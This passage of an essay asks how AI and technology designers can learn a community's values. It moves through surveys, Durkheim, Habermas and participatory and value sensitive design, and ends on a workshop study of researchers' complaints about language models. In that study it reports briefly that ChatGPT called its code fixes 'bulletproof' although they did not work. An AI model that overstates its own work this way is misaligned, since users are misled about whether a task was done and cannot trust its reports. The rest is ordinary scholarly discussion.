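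But Geertz had to do fieldwork first. Schmer-Galunder says this usually takes one to three years and calls it impractical for AI. Anyone who writes a description has also interpreted the case. "Missed his dose" could mean that the father forgot, refused or was asleep, and a nurse in a hurry may write the same three words each time. Fuller notes would help, but they would reduce the privacy that the assistant should protect.

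A longer description also can't restore the hidden context behind the judgements the system learned from. In an example from Arzberger and colleagues, a rater under severe stress chooses a sympathetic reply over practical advice, and the developers' method records a general preference for sympathy. To prevent this, Arzberger and colleagues propose that developers record raters' reasons and circumstances, and keep asking users about theirs once the system is running.

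Judgements about richer cases are harder to combine, however. If ten thousand people each judge a different twelve-page case, rather than the same one-line case, the designers have only one answer per case. They or their model must then determine which cases are alike enough to be evidence about one another. For example, they must decide whether a daughter who visits every week is relevantly like a son who phones every night. That is itself a moral judgement, of the kind the designers had hoped to get from the survey.

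So context can sometimes become data. Still, some of what matters on a ward isn't in anyone's notes, and people at a distance often don't know what to ask for. Critics can't demand complete descriptions either, since a nurse in her first week manages without one, partly because she can ask the father.

### Sorting answers by place and time

If ethics varies between places and changes over the years, designers can keep survey answers from each place separate and repeat the survey. For example, an assistant in a Japanese care home could use answers from Japan and be updated with next year's answers. Arzberger and colleagues accept separating answers by place. They don't want designers to treat every situation individually, and they think factors such as culture and location often identify groups of people with shared values.

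Sorting respondents into narrow groups leaves few people in each. If designers divide ten thousand respondents by fifty regions, five age groups and four kinds of care home, the thousand groups contain ten people each on average. A percentage based on ten people has a margin of error of about 30 points. Statisticians can improve the estimate by using data from similar groups, but they have to assume that those groups are similar. The designers also have to choose the categories. On a question about family secrets, residents whose children once took money from them might have more in common with each other than with neighbours of the same age, but no standard form would group them together.

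A repeated survey can show that opinion has changed without showing why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes in oppressive or addictive conditions. Suppose most residents object to the assistant's microphone in January and few do by December. Residents may have found it harmless, or they may have given up complaining because nobody listened. A designer who needs to know which explanation is right should ask residents for their reasons, and should be ready to hear that the microphone should be removed.

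Sorting and repetition are therefore reasonable ways to handle variation between places and slow historical change, provided that there are enough respondents. They work less well when people form their values through practice. Before the assistant arrived, residents had no settled view about whether a machine may pass on what they mutter to themselves at night, because the question had never come up. A survey would still get answers, but many would be guesses about living with a machine that nobody had tried. Designers could install the assistant for a trial and ask again afterwards, though somebody would have to decide what to try and what counts as failure. Much of ethics doesn't require such a trial, including the rule that staff shouldn't steal from residents.

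### Norms that nearly everyone shares

The rule against stealing from residents suggests a further objection, that some of ethics hardly depends on the situation. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues against Dancy that it is hard not to see certain principles as invariant. His example is that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against an act. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker particularism, on which only some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another. That view seems more plausible than Dancy's. The pleasure in a joke can count for or against telling it, but it is hard to think of a case in which a dog's pain counts in favour of hurting it.

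A principle can be invariant without being popular, and vice versa. Crisp's claim is about what counts as a reason, and a whole society could overlook a reason, as people did when they baited bears for fun. Rumsey (2010) offers more useful evidence of what people have in common. In *Ethics, Language, and Human Sociality*, he argues that elements of the ethical are built into the core of language, and that philosophers of many kinds agree that ethics involves acting with regard for others. That is some reason to expect common ground between communities, but regard for others is so general a requirement that both the daughter and the nurse who refuses to answer her could claim to be showing it.

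An aggregated survey is good at finding norms that nearly everybody shares. For these norms, a vote, an average and a Borda count will give much the same result, and it won't depend much on who replied, so designers probably wouldn't need ten thousand respondents. The survey would still be a useful check on designers who assume that everyone thinks as they do.

Critics of aggregation therefore have to give up the claim that every moral consideration depends on its situation. They can keep Ross's more modest claim that what we should do overall depends on the situation. A vet who sets a dog's broken leg is right to do so, even though the pain she causes counts against it. Asscher and Musolesi describe a common view of professional ethics with a similar structure, in which general moral principles rank above a profession's rules and the situation affects how the two are reconciled. In the care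 home, nearly everyone may agree that the staff should respect the father's confidences and should not let him come to serious harm. But whether one missed tablet is serious enough to justify breaking a confidence depends on which tablet it was, what he missed yesterday, and what he would say if asked.

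## Could an observer learn a community's ethics, or must the community take part?

A nurse can see from the father's chart which tablet he missed and whether he missed one yesterday. The chart doesn't record what he would say if asked, but after looking after him for three years she can probably predict it. People often learn things about each other that depend on context without designing anything together. A new son-in-law, for example, learns which subjects his wife's family avoids at dinner. So the designers may only need someone to observe the ward over a long period, without collaborating with the people there.

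### Learning from how people react

In the "grounded ethics" of Dull and colleagues, such a person would go on behalf of technology companies. Its theory comes from Durkheim's *Sociologie et Philosophie*, mainly from a 1906 lecture on how to recognise a moral rule from the outside. He proposed looking at what happens when somebody breaks it. A man who ignores the rules of hygiene may fall ill, and a doctor could predict the illness from what he did. If he kills someone, other people blame him, but nobody could predict the blame from the killing alone, since people don't blame a soldier for killing in a war. The blame depends on a rule that forbids the act, which is why Durkheim treated sanctions as evidence of moral rules. Karsenti explains in *Durkheim and the Moral Fact* that courts apply legal sanctions, while moral sanctions are diffuse, so anybody can apply them, as when nobody keeps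 a seat at lunch for a nurse who gossips about a resident.

Durkheim also gave a reason to distrust surveys. He held that every society has a common morality, which its courts and public opinion use to judge people, but that each person sees it from a different angle. One man feels strongly about keeping contracts and hardly at all about charity, and his neighbour may be the reverse. Durkheim therefore set individual consciences aside when studying a society's morality. In an earlier essay he compared shared beliefs to a chemical synthesis, in which everybody contributes something but nobody holds the whole. On this view, the ten thousand answers about the daughter are partial views of a common rule, and averaging them may not recover it. A survey could avoid some of this difficulty by asking people how others on the ward would treat a nurse who told the daughter, instead of asking what they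 think themselves.

Dull and his co-authors list three features of their framework. It is bottom-up, so the researcher looks for the shortcuts, trade-offs and irregularities in how people live with their morality. It assumes that moral facts can change, some more easily than others. It also depends on the application, so the researcher studies only the part of life that a product could alter. They admit that this last restriction is partly due to limited resources, because few companies would pay to study a whole society's ethics.

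Dull and colleagues use privacy as their main example of why context matters. Besides the smart speaker that beeped during a private conversation, they mention Google Glass, which were glasses with a built-in camera. Most people had accepted smartphone photography, but many objected to the glasses, so a designer who inferred from phones that people don't mind cameras would have been badly wrong. Dull and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare at least four settings: private spaces, friends' homes, shared places such as offices, and fully public ones. They would also study both bystanders and buyers, and ask whether people judge a feature differently once they know how the company makes money from it.

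Observation alone can't show how people will react to something that doesn't exist yet, so the consultants also run experiments. To study augmented-reality glasses, which display information in front of the wearer's eyes, they organised a trivia night. They gave one team high-tech-looking glasses and the answers, and its members pretended to receive information through the glasses as they kept answering correctly. The other teams didn't complain during the rounds, but there was uproar when the organisers had counted the results and were about to award the prizes.

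This is good evidence that the stakes affect whether people object. It also shows how easily an observer could go wrong, because a researcher who left before the prizes would have concluded that nobody minded. Dull and his co-authors think the other teams kept quiet because people are reluctant to call out a cheat. That is plausible, but the teams may also have assumed that the glasses were part of the entertainment, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask them.

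The same problem affects Durkheim's method more generally. Karsenti reports the objection that people respect some obligations whose violation brings no sanction. He answers that, for Durkheim, it didn't matter whether a particular breach carried a real risk of punishment. This may answer the objection to the theory, but it doesn't help an observer who can see only how people react. In the care home, a resident who depends on a nurse to get out of bed may say nothing when she reads his letters. He would be silent because he depends on her, but an observer could mistake the lack of a sanction for permission.

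Companies would receive the findings as trade-offs: which virtues compete in a situation, what the people involved would lose with each choice, and how they usually decide. Dull and colleagues hope that executives will then have to weigh the same considerations as the people they affect. They also rightly worry that the research could become a "rubber-stamp" for products. From the trivia night, a company could learn to make its glasses fairer or to hide the unfairness until after the prizes. The paper calls the framework "incompletely tested" and describes no product that a company changed because of it. It also advises researchers to rely on existing ethnographies for a society's cultural background because new ones take too long. An observer paid by companies would therefore spend less time with a community than one who might learn a ward's ethics.

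### Laidlaw's objection and Fassin's answer

Some anthropologists doubt that sanctions are the right thing to look for. Laidlaw (2017), in *Ethics / morality*, objects that Durkheim turned morality into a mechanical process that makes individuals into working parts of society. In Durkheim's account, people are free only in how willingly they do what society requires of them anyway. Laidlaw asks what becomes of people who doubt the dominant values or can't reconcile conflicting ones.

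Suppose the nurses on a ward are usually vague when residents ask how ill they are, and a new nurse starts telling them the truth. Her colleagues are cold to her for a month. An observer who follows Durkheim would call the rule she broke a moral fact, because her colleagues punished her for breaking it. But she may be acting on a moral conviction of her own, and in ten years the whole ward may agree with her.

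Fassin (2014), in *The ethical turn in anthropology*, answered an earlier version of Laidlaw's objection. He thinks both followers and critics have simplified Durkheim, who explicitly denied that duty is the whole of morality. Durkheim wrote that nobody can perform an act merely because somebody commands it. The act must also seem desirable in some way, and even then it takes effort and self-constraint. Fassin finds this language close to that of today's anthropologists of ethics.

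The 1906 lecture supports Fassin on this point, so the charge that Durkheim treated people as machines is too strong. The lecture supports him less on disagreement. Durkheim describes a person's effort to rise above her own nature and do what morality requires. He assumes that a group has one well-defined morality, and he sets aside the different versions of it in people's heads. The new nurse has no trouble making herself follow the rule, but she quarrels with her colleagues because she thinks it is wrong.

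Dull and colleagues cite Fassin's reading to focus on individuals' experience of choice and conflict. That experience is sensible for a designer to study, but Durkheim left it out, and focusing on it weakens the case for relying on sanctions. A nurse who agonises for an hour and then does the usual thing provokes no reaction, so an observer would have to hear about her struggle from her.

### What the participants know

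According to the knowledge argument, members of a community know things that an observer will miss. Some of this knowledge is private, like the nurse's hour of doubt, and some concerns what an event means to the people in it. If the father switches the assistant off every evening at six, he may be protecting his privacy, saving electricity, or keeping his usual prayer time. An observer might see him do this a hundred times without learning why.

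Observers can also read their own values into what they see. Laidlaw complains that social scientists who look for "agency", people's capacity to act for themselves, tend to build in their own views about how people ought to use their freedom. Fassin agrees that they often recognise agency only when people openly resist in the way the observers expect. A researcher who dislikes surveillance might notice the one resident who unplugs the assistant and assume she speaks for the ward. The researcher might overlook the twenty who have started to whisper, or the three who are delighted with the assistant.

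The best reply is that ethnographers know all this, which is why they talk to people. They can ask the father why he switches the assistant off, compare his answer with his daughter's, and return a month later to check. Members of a community miss things too. A nurse who has worked on a ward for twenty years may no longer notice something a newcomer might notice within an hour, such as staff talking over residents' heads. If Durkheim was right that each person sees the common morality from their own angle, no participant has a complete view, and someone who listens to all of them may understand the ward better than any one of them.

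Asking people about their values isn't a perfect remedy. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* criticises methods that treat values as inner preferences researchers can identify by asking. It uses discursive psychology, which studies what people are doing when they talk, to examine how designers answer interview questions about their values. A person who answers such a question may be defending her work or trying to seem thoughtful, so her answer isn't simply a report of what guides her. Interviews with residents could have the same problem. A resident who tells a researcher that the staff are wonderful may mean it, or he may be worried about who will read the notes.

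This suggests a stronger version of the knowledge argument, in which what people reveal depends on how they expect it to be used. Nurses are unlikely to tell an ethnographer who reports to management which confidences they keep from patients' relatives. They might if they could decide what goes into the report or stop the assistant from using what they said. In that case, giving participants some control would produce better knowledge, but this would need to be tested and probably differs between wards. An independent researcher who promised confidentiality might learn as much, and people who share control of a project have their own reasons to present themselves well.

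By itself, the knowledge argument supports a demanding kind of consultation, in which the researcher brings her interpretation back to the people she observed and lets them correct it. But a person can supply every fact the designers need without having any say in what the designers build.

### Values that nobody holds yet

The formation argument makes the stronger claim that, on some questions, the community has no finished view for an observer to learn. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves criticise what they describe as a common two-step approach to values in design, in which designers first try to understand values better and then apply what they have understood. Grounded ethics and surveys both follow these steps. In grounded ethics, an ethnographer carries out the first step and a company carries out the second.

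JafariNaimi and her co-authors object that the same value can be worth having in one part of a design and harmful in another, so understanding the value in advance doesn't tell designers what to do with it. They would begin with a situation in which somebody has to act, and ask what the situation is and what action it requires. A value serves in this inquiry as a hypothesis that suggests what to look at and what to try, as being together did for the family that banned phones at dinner. Dewey, whom they follow, thought inquiry changes an unsettled situation into a settled one, rather than only collecting information about it.

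In a trial at the care home, residents, nurses and relatives might agree to protect privacy, and take this to mean that the assistant will tell nobody outside the ward anything. Two weeks later, a woman with poor eyesight might have missed her eye drops four times because her son no longer reminds her by phone. He relied on the ward to tell him when she forgot, and she hadn't connected his reminders with privacy. The group would then have to decide whether the rule was wrong only in her case, or whether they were wrong to think of privacy as silence when they wanted control over who is told. An ethnographer could not have discovered their view on this before the trial, because no one on the ward had one.

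*Value in Design* says the pragmatist view behind this argument starts from valuation, an activity, while other accounts start from value as a thing. On this view, people look for the best feasible way to achieve their purposes within the constraints of a particular situation. If people work out what they value partly by working through constraints, then whoever sets the constraints, including a designer, influences the values. For example, a supplier whose software can only alert "all relatives" or "no relatives" makes it hard for anyone on the ward to think of choosing between a son and a brother.

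One serious reply is that the argument shows that somebody has to experiment, but not that the community has to. JafariNaimi and her co-authors support their position with a study of professional designers, who might revise their understanding of privacy by building prototypes in a studio. A second reply is that an observer could watch the trial. If the group's idea of privacy changes, she can record the new idea, and the designers can use it without inviting the group to take part in the design.

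The problem with the first reply is that it matters who finds out that a hypothesis has failed. Designers in a studio would not have missed any eye drops themselves. They can and should simulate many situations, but they would first have to think of poor eyesight and a helpful son, whereas people who live with a system run into its consequences without having to imagine them.

The second reply is better. It correctly separates forming a value from having a share in the design, since people often form values about products without meeting the manufacturer. But someone has to decide what the ward tries next. If the company decides alone, the residents can react only to the options it thought of, and the observer will record values formed in response to those options. The observer is also partly a participant. Fassin holds that the observer and the people observed jointly construct the ethics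 in an ethnographer's account, because the ethnographer has to isolate it from lives in which people rarely act for purely moral reasons. He considers her contribution legitimate as long as she remembers that she made it. If the observer inevitably helps shape what counts as the ward's ethics, it is odd to deny the residents a share in shaping it.

Where people have to work out a value by living with a new system, the formation argument supports giving them a share in shaping it. They should be able to propose what to try, say what would count as failure, and reopen the question afterwards. The argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest, because people arrive with many values already formed. It also gives nobody a veto, since a person can contribute a great deal to an inquiry and still have their view rejected at the end.

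### Who has the authority to decide?

If an observer knew without error what every resident thinks, and what each would come to think after a year with the assistant, the knowledge and formation arguments would give the designers no reason to involve anyone else. Many people would still feel that something was missing if the home installed the assistant on her word.

Durkheim's theory makes this worry more pressing. Critics told him that it would bind people to prevailing moral opinion. He replied that opinion can be mistaken about its own society, for instance because it lags behind social change, and that the science of morality can correct it. His reply allows dissenters to be right, but it also allows an expert to tell the residents that their dislike of microphones is left over from an earlier age. Durkheim separated knowing a morality from judging it, and said that his lecture dealt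 only with the first. So even a perfect account of the ward's moral facts would not settle whether the home ought to follow them, or who is entitled to decide.

The most influential answer comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to the discourse principle in his *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a norm of action is valid if and only if "all possibly affected persons could agree" to it "as participants in rational discourses". Someone is affected if people generally following the norm would have foreseeable effects on her interests. A rational discourse is a discussion decided by reasons alone, in which anyone concerned may take part, question or introduce any claim, and say what she needs, without pressure to agree. For moral norms, Habermas adds a more specific test. Everyone affected must be able to accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm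 would have for each person's interests.

The principle rules out more than a majority vote would. "The assistant may tell relatives about missed doses" might win by 27 votes to 23, but it isn't valid if residents with good reasons to object could not accept it in such a discussion. It also isn't valid just because people would put up with it. Grounded ethics looks for what people will and won't accept, and residents may accept a lot because they are tired or have nowhere else to live. Habermas asks what they could accept because of the reasons given in the discussion, without that pressure.

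If a norm is valid when people could agree to it, the perfect observer might work out what they could agree to without a discussion. Habermas rejects this in his earlier work on discourse ethics, arguing that justifying a norm takes a real discussion, which one person can't carry out alone. People tend to mistake their own point of view for everyone's, and they may understand their own needs differently once they have heard other people's. These are good reasons, but they largely repeat the arguments about knowledge and formation, and they have no force against an observer who already knew how the discussion would go. The principle therefore supports real discussion because no such observer exists, which is a practical reason, though a very strong one.

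A purer argument from authority says that people are entitled to decide some matters whatever anyone else knows. The tenants, for example, are entitled to choose their paint even if their landlord can predict their choice. A perfect observer doesn't weaken this argument. It is hard to say which matters these are, because being affected by a decision isn't enough to earn a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but none is entitled to a vote on it. Similarly, the assistant affects the company's competitors and the daughter's husband, who has to listen to her worry, but neither has much claim to decide how it works. The father's claim is stronger because the assistant sits in his bedroom and passes on facts about his body, and because he can't easily leave.

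Real discussions also don't meet Habermas's conditions. Some residents have dementia and can't follow an argument, so somebody has to speak for them. Others will defer to the staff, who have more power. If a discussion ends without agreement, the principle supplies no valid norm, but the assistant must still do something when the daughter asks her question. For political decisions, Habermas allows a majority to settle the matter for now, as long as the minority can reopen it with better arguments. A care home could do the same, with a fixed date for review.

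The discourse principle therefore requires more than consultation. Everyone affected must be able to challenge a proposed rule, and the people proposing it must give an answer that those affected could accept. This resembles a veto, except that an objection needs reasons, so a relative who said no and refused to explain would not have shown that the rule was invalid.

An ordinary veto lets one person block a decision without persuading anybody, and it always favours the status quo. If the assistant were already allowed to tell all relatives everything, and any relative could veto a change to its rules, one brother who liked hearing the news could keep that rule in place. A veto is easier to justify when the holder is protecting something that is theirs to control, and when blocking the system leaves other people no worse off than they were without it. On those grounds, the father should be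 able to stop the assistant from passing on his medical information. The residents together also have a reasonable claim to refuse the assistant altogether, since it would be a new presence in their home, although a resident who needs it to call for help at night would have a reason to object.

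## How are values developed with the people involved?

Even if the residents are entitled to refuse the assistant, the designers wouldn't know from a refusal what to build instead. The people on the ward would have to work that out together, and somebody would have to organise the work.

*Rekindling values in participatory design* (Iversen, Halskov and Leong, 2010) describes three phases in which the designer helps values emerge, develops them with the participants, and supports their grounding. In the first phase, participants put into words what matters to them. In the second, they explore what those values could mean in unfamiliar situations. Grounding then ties the result to the finished design and to the lives of the people who will use it. *Values-led participatory design* (2012) calls the process recursive, so a group may return to an earlier phase when a trial brings up something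 new.

### A floor for learning on

*Values-led Participatory Design as a pursuit of meaningful alternatives* (Leong and Iversen, 2015) illustrates all three phases with Wizefloor, an interactive floor that pupils control by moving on it while a camera tracks them. Wizefloor came out of a project from 2004 to 2006 in which designers were commissioned to develop new learning technology for Danish schools.

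The designers began by working with municipal officials, researchers from several disciplines, teachers, school administrators and pupils. Representatives of each group gave a short talk about technology in education, and more than 300 pupils compiled a dossier on the classroom of the future. Teachers and administrators wanted pupils to learn together instead of competing. Teachers and designers valued kinesthetic learning, in which pupils use their whole bodies. The pupils wanted their school to be open, democratic and inclusive. A good questionnaire might have identified similar values.

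The designers used invented situations to develop the values of kinesthetic and collaborative learning, because people who set out to improve a classroom tend to picture the one they know. In a three-hour workshop, 15 teachers, architects, researchers and other adults devised new sports for a 2020 Olympics in Andorra. The designers told them that because Andorra is tiny, every event had to fit on a surface of four metres by three, the size of the floor. One result was Bob the Blind Builder, a game in which pupils direct a blindfolded classmate who is building a geometric figure out of foam blocks. The builder learns the shapes by handling them, while the others have to agree on what to tell him and use the right words. A teacher can look at this game and say whether it would work with her class, whereas nearly everyone approves of movement and collaboration in general.

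Six months later, twelve pupils aged 11 to 14 played detectives beside the real floor. The designers laid out a mannequin and some clues, and told the pupils that the murder would not happen until 2020. The floor had no programs yet, so the pupils had to imagine what it could do, and a designer playing the technician answered their requests. A group of boys wanted the floor to measure the distances and angles between the killer's footprints. The designers later included this idea in one of the floor's learning programs.

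The designers relied mainly on the teachers to ground the values, because the teachers could judge what would be manageable in an ordinary lesson. The designers also encouraged the pupils to use what they had learned in their school subjects to solve the imaginary tasks. The project ultimately produced programs for practising mathematics and languages, and by 2015 Wizefloor was on sale in more than 20 countries.

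At first, the participants imagined school technology as a classroom in which every pupil had a computer with fast internet. By the end, according to Leong and Iversen, the teachers could think of technology as a floor that pupils share, and most participants no longer saw technology as beyond their influence.

It is less clear that anybody's values changed. The teachers had favoured learning together from the beginning and still did, but they had found another way to achieve it. The designers may have led them to it, since the designers had been working on technology for whole-body movement before the teachers mentioned kinesthetic learning. Leong and Iversen call this overlap serendipitous. They follow only two of the values through the project, both from adults, and the evidence that the participants changed their minds is the designers' own account.

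Leong and Iversen accept that designers bring their own values to a project, and say designers should negotiate their decisions with the participants. This is harder if the designers can't tell which values are their own. In their review of a tool for ethical practice in design with children, Van Mechelen, Zaman and colleagues say one of its main challenges is separating a project's values from the researcher's personal ones. In the care home, a designer who dislikes microphones could at least say so at the first meeting, so the residents can take it into account.

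### Value sensitive design

A better-known approach, value sensitive design, dates from the 1990s and depends less on workshops. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* explains that the approach combines conceptual, technical and empirical investigations, which designers repeat as the work goes on. In the care home, the designers would begin the conceptual investigation by asking whom the assistant affects, what privacy and safety mean there, and how the two might conflict. In the empirical investigation, they would interview and observe residents, relatives and nurses. In the technical one, they would examine what the assistant makes easy or difficult, such as alerting one relative without alerting them all.

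The approach distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. A visitor whose voice the system's microphone picks up would be an indirect stakeholder. Designers following this approach also distinguish between their own values, the stakeholders' values and the values that the technology explicitly supports.

Leong and Iversen mainly object to a list of twelve values "of ethical import" by Friedman and Kahn, two of the founders of value sensitive design. They consider it a universal checklist and want values to emerge from the participants instead. Other critics disagree about how serious the fault is. *Negotiation of values as driver in community-based PD* (Grönvall, Malmborg and Messeter, 2016) compares several accounts of values in design. Muller and Borning, another of the founders, would keep such lists if each came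 with a description of the culture and viewpoint behind it. Le Dantec and his co-authors object that any list gives its writers' definitions priority over the values that people in the setting express.

Participatory designers can easily exaggerate this contrast. Value sensitive designers also study the people concerned and revise their analysis, and the three investigations don't require a fixed list. A list can also help by reminding designers of a value that no participant has raised. For example, if no visitors come to the care-home workshop, the participants may never mention visitors' privacy.

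Value sensitive design and values-led participatory design differ more clearly in who interprets a value once it has been named. After studying the residents, a value sensitive designer can work out by herself what privacy requires of the assistant. In values-led participatory design, the residents do this with her and may change their minds along the way. The difference matters most if people form some of their values by working through a new situation.

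### When participants disagree

Leong and Iversen recommend that designers reframe a conflict of values. The participants look at it from different angles, often in an imagined future, until they find an alternative that serves both values. For example, the father and daughter might stop arguing about whether the assistant should report missed doses if somebody suggested that it remind him twice and then call a nurse.

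Sometimes no such alternative exists. Grönvall and colleagues studied three community projects in which people continued to disagree, and they don't think designers should expect consensus. They take the word "agonistic" from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who uses it for disputes in which opponents argue vigorously but tolerate each other. They call the negotiation "thinging", after the *thing*, an assembly where early Nordic and Germanic societies settled disputes.

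In one project close to the care-home case, researchers and participants in a Danish municipality designed a tablet system for the people who look after an older person living at home, including professional carers, relatives and volunteers. Relatives couldn't understand why a carer wouldn't change a light bulb. The carers' safety rules didn't allow it, and five more minutes with each client could have added up to nearly an hour a day. Some voluntary organisations refused certain tasks on principle, because if volunteers did work that the municipality owed people, officials might stop noticing that anyone needed it.

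The system gave everyone a shared calendar where they could see what needed doing and negotiate who would do it. By the end of the project, relatives who had believed the carers didn't understand the real needs thought the carers were doing what they could with the resources available. This was useful, but the relatives had learned a fact about the carers' work and still cared about the same things as before. A leaflet explaining the safety rules might have achieved part of this change. The municipality was pleased with the project but found no way to continue with the tablets afterwards.

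The people involved in a Copenhagen project to develop outdoor activities for older people in a park disagreed about its purpose. The municipality wanted to spend less on care and had a policy of "healthy ageing". A national association for older people feared cuts to existing services, and some participants thought that after a long working life they had a right to be lazy. A company wanted a product to sell as soon as possible, while the researchers wanted to keep experimenting.

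The municipality's representative gained the older people's trust over months and years by showing that he or she understood their objections to official policy. According to Grönvall and colleagues, the representative came to accept informal socialising as an alternative approach to healthy ageing, and later set up similar groups in other parks. This is a better example of somebody revising a value, or at least a goal, because of what other participants wanted. The company kept its commercial aims, but found consulting work to sell while it waited for a finished product.

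The third project took place in the East City of Cape Town, where some people make a living informally by watching parked cars or unpacking goods. Many business owners took them for criminals. Because of a by-law against loitering, the workers had to negotiate with security guards for permission to stand in the street. The security company moved its guards every month, which disrupted any understanding the workers had reached with them. The researchers tried and failed to involve the workers through the usual participatory techniques. They then worked with a local charity and a recycling centre to develop an app that let businesses announce that they had waste ready for the workers to collect and exchange for cash.

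Grönvall and colleagues report that some business owners came to recognise the workers, at least partly, as citizens. This change seems to have come more from dealing with the workers than from discussing values with them. But the researchers inferred people's values partly from their actions, and an owner may be glad to have his cardboard collected without thinking any better of the worker who collects it. Some of the businesses kept paying for the security operations.

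The researchers describe the results of all three projects as fairly volatile. In Cape Town, a fall in the price of recyclable waste could bring back the old conflict. Such volatility doesn't fit well with their definition of values, which Leong and Iversen share, as "enduring beliefs" about how to behave or what to aim for. If the price of cardboard can reverse an owner's opinion of his neighbours, he has probably accepted a convenient arrangement without changing an enduring belief. The projects give good evidence that people who disagree can find ways to work together, but weaker evidence that doing so changes their values.

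### Twelve researchers and their chatbots

None of these projects concerned a language model. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked how users of language models would want to take part in aligning them. Arzberger also led *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, the earlier paper on how values vary with the situation. The participants in the new study were 12 researchers from fields including machine learning, design, communication and the humanities. They ranged from novices to experts in using language models as research assistants. They met in four groups of three, each for about three hours. One group met in person and the other three met online.

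Two weeks before the workshops, participants received a "misalignment diary", a digital form for recording moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. For each incident, they wrote down what they had asked for and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how it turned out. Because the definition was broad, the complaints varied widely. Some models had invented authors, quotations or links. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another complained that ChatGPT called its code fixes "bulletproof" although they didn't work. A few participants recorded no misalignment.

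Most participants who tried to correct a model rewrote their instructions, in one case with angry wording. Others started a new conversation or asked for a workaround. One participant did not want to learn tricks for writing better prompts.

In the first phase of the workshop, each participant described two incidents from the diary. They said what had happened, then why it mattered, and then which value was at stake. The researchers explained what they meant by a value but didn't provide a list of values, because it might have influenced the answers. Each group then clustered its incidents and chose one kind of misalignment to work on.

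One participant wrote in their diary that they had asked ChatGPT how to protect people from distress during a study. The response suggested that the study would be true to people's lived experience only if it involved them during mental health crises. The participant's group went on to decide that it wanted a model that would let members work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly", through nuanced interactions that included reflection by the researchers themselves.

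In the second phase, the groups turned their complaints into goals like this one and imagined how to reach them. Participants chose pictures as metaphors, took verbs from them, and sketched controls for a new interface. The participant with the distress study compared using a model to herding goats, which seem under control until a few wander off. Herding takes expertise, and the participant wanted some warning of how unruly the goats were likely to be and on what terrain. The resulting sketch showed an interface that made the assumptions behind a model's answers visible.

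Participants most often mentioned scientific integrity and reliability. They also mentioned intellectual humility, replicability, nuance and confidence in one's own knowledge, along with commitments beyond research, such as sustainability, respect and care for other people. They tended to want transparency and consistency from the model because these would help them act with integrity themselves. One group noticed that its values conflicted, since repeatedly querying a model to get a reliable answer uses more energy.

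Arzberger and colleagues grouped the participants' ideas into four roles for users.

| Role | What the user does | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | Adjusts the model to the task and to the user's values | Sliders for trading one value against another |
| Sensemaker | Finds out how the model interprets the world | A map of where the material behind an answer comes from |
| Boundary setter | Decides when not to use the model | A daily limit on use |
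| Community steward | Helps to build shared habits and responsibility | A shared library of effective prompts |

The boundary setter is the most interesting of these. Several groups treated not using a model as a legitimate response to misalignment, and the group concerned with vulnerable people saw withdrawal as an active choice that followed from its values. Raters cannot record this choice in the comparisons used to train a reward model. A researcher who thinks that no chatbot should advise on people in a crisis could express this only by declining to rate, and her view would then be missing from the data.

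The study has serious limits. Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through personal academic networks, so the results are weak evidence about other researchers and weaker evidence about people outside universities. Many participants struggled to identify a value from a bad response and then turn that value into a design, and several proposals remained vague. Nobody built or tested any of the interfaces. The researchers argue that existing techniques could support some of them, for example by linking a slider to the model's internal workings, but a slider marked "nuance" might not make the answers more nuanced.

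Compared with the school project, the workshops therefore covered the emergence of values and part of their development, but not their grounding. Unlike residents of a ward, the participants also didn't have to live with one another's decisions. Several said they wouldn't always want to correct a model or reflect on its mistakes. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional and that companies remain responsible for the systems they build.

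### What the designer has at the end

If the same 12 researchers had instead compared 500 pairs of chatbot replies, the developers could have fitted a model to their choices and predicted fairly well which replies they would prefer. The developers might have learned that the researchers disliked overconfident answers, but they would not have learned why the advice about people in crisis was wrong, that some researchers wanted to see which countries an answer drew on, or that others would rather not use a chatbot for certain work at all.

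But the diary that uncovered the bad advice was a questionnaire with open questions, and a developer could send the same form to ten thousand people, so surveys can also collect incidents and reasons. In the workshops, participants went on to compare the incidents, decide which problem mattered most, and propose remedies that a developer might not have put on a form. In the school project, teachers also helped to shape the floor and, according to Leong and Iversen, were committed to the ideas behind it. A survey can't produce that commitment, but it can measure how many people want a feature, and 12 participants are too few for that.

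Workshops don't avoid the problem of combining answers either. Each group had to agree on one problem and one goal. The group that had noticed its values conflict agreed on a goal that mentions reliability, sustainability, honesty about the model's limits and the environmental effects of using it. Its members may have settled their differences by including everything. Arzberger and colleagues analysed mainly what participants wrote and made, and consulted the transcripts of their conversations only selectively, so a reader can't tell who persuaded whom, or whether anyone gave way because they were tired.

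The researchers then combined the answers again. Two of them sorted the material separately and discussed their interpretations until they reached a consensus. They deliberately didn't measure how often they had agreed, because they regard interpretation as inseparable from the person doing it. That is reasonable for exploratory research, but readers can't check how far the four roles depend on the two people who devised them, whereas they can repeat the calculation behind the Moral Machine's averages.

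This kind of combining has an advantage over averaging because it can preserve an unusual idea. Only one participant proposed a daily limit, and it still became an example of a role, whereas one vote out of 12 would not have changed the winner. However, the researchers decide which unusual ideas are worth keeping. Designers in the care home could limit this power by pinning up their draft themes in the day room, next to the residents' original comments, and asking the residents to cross out whatever they don't recognise and add whatever is missing.

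## What changes when the work is done in a particular place?

The 12 researchers in the chatbot workshops had similar jobs but little else in common. If one wanted a more cautious model and another wanted a quicker one, each could choose separately. People who live on the same street can't make separate choices about a camera on a lamppost, because it films all of them whether or not they agree to it.

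In place-based work, designers deal with people who have more in common than using the same product. Residents of a place use the same roads and depend on the same council and landlords. They also share a history, and often a way of speaking, that affects how they understand a question. Most of them, including those who never wanted the system, will still be there after the designers leave.

### A neighbourhood tired of research

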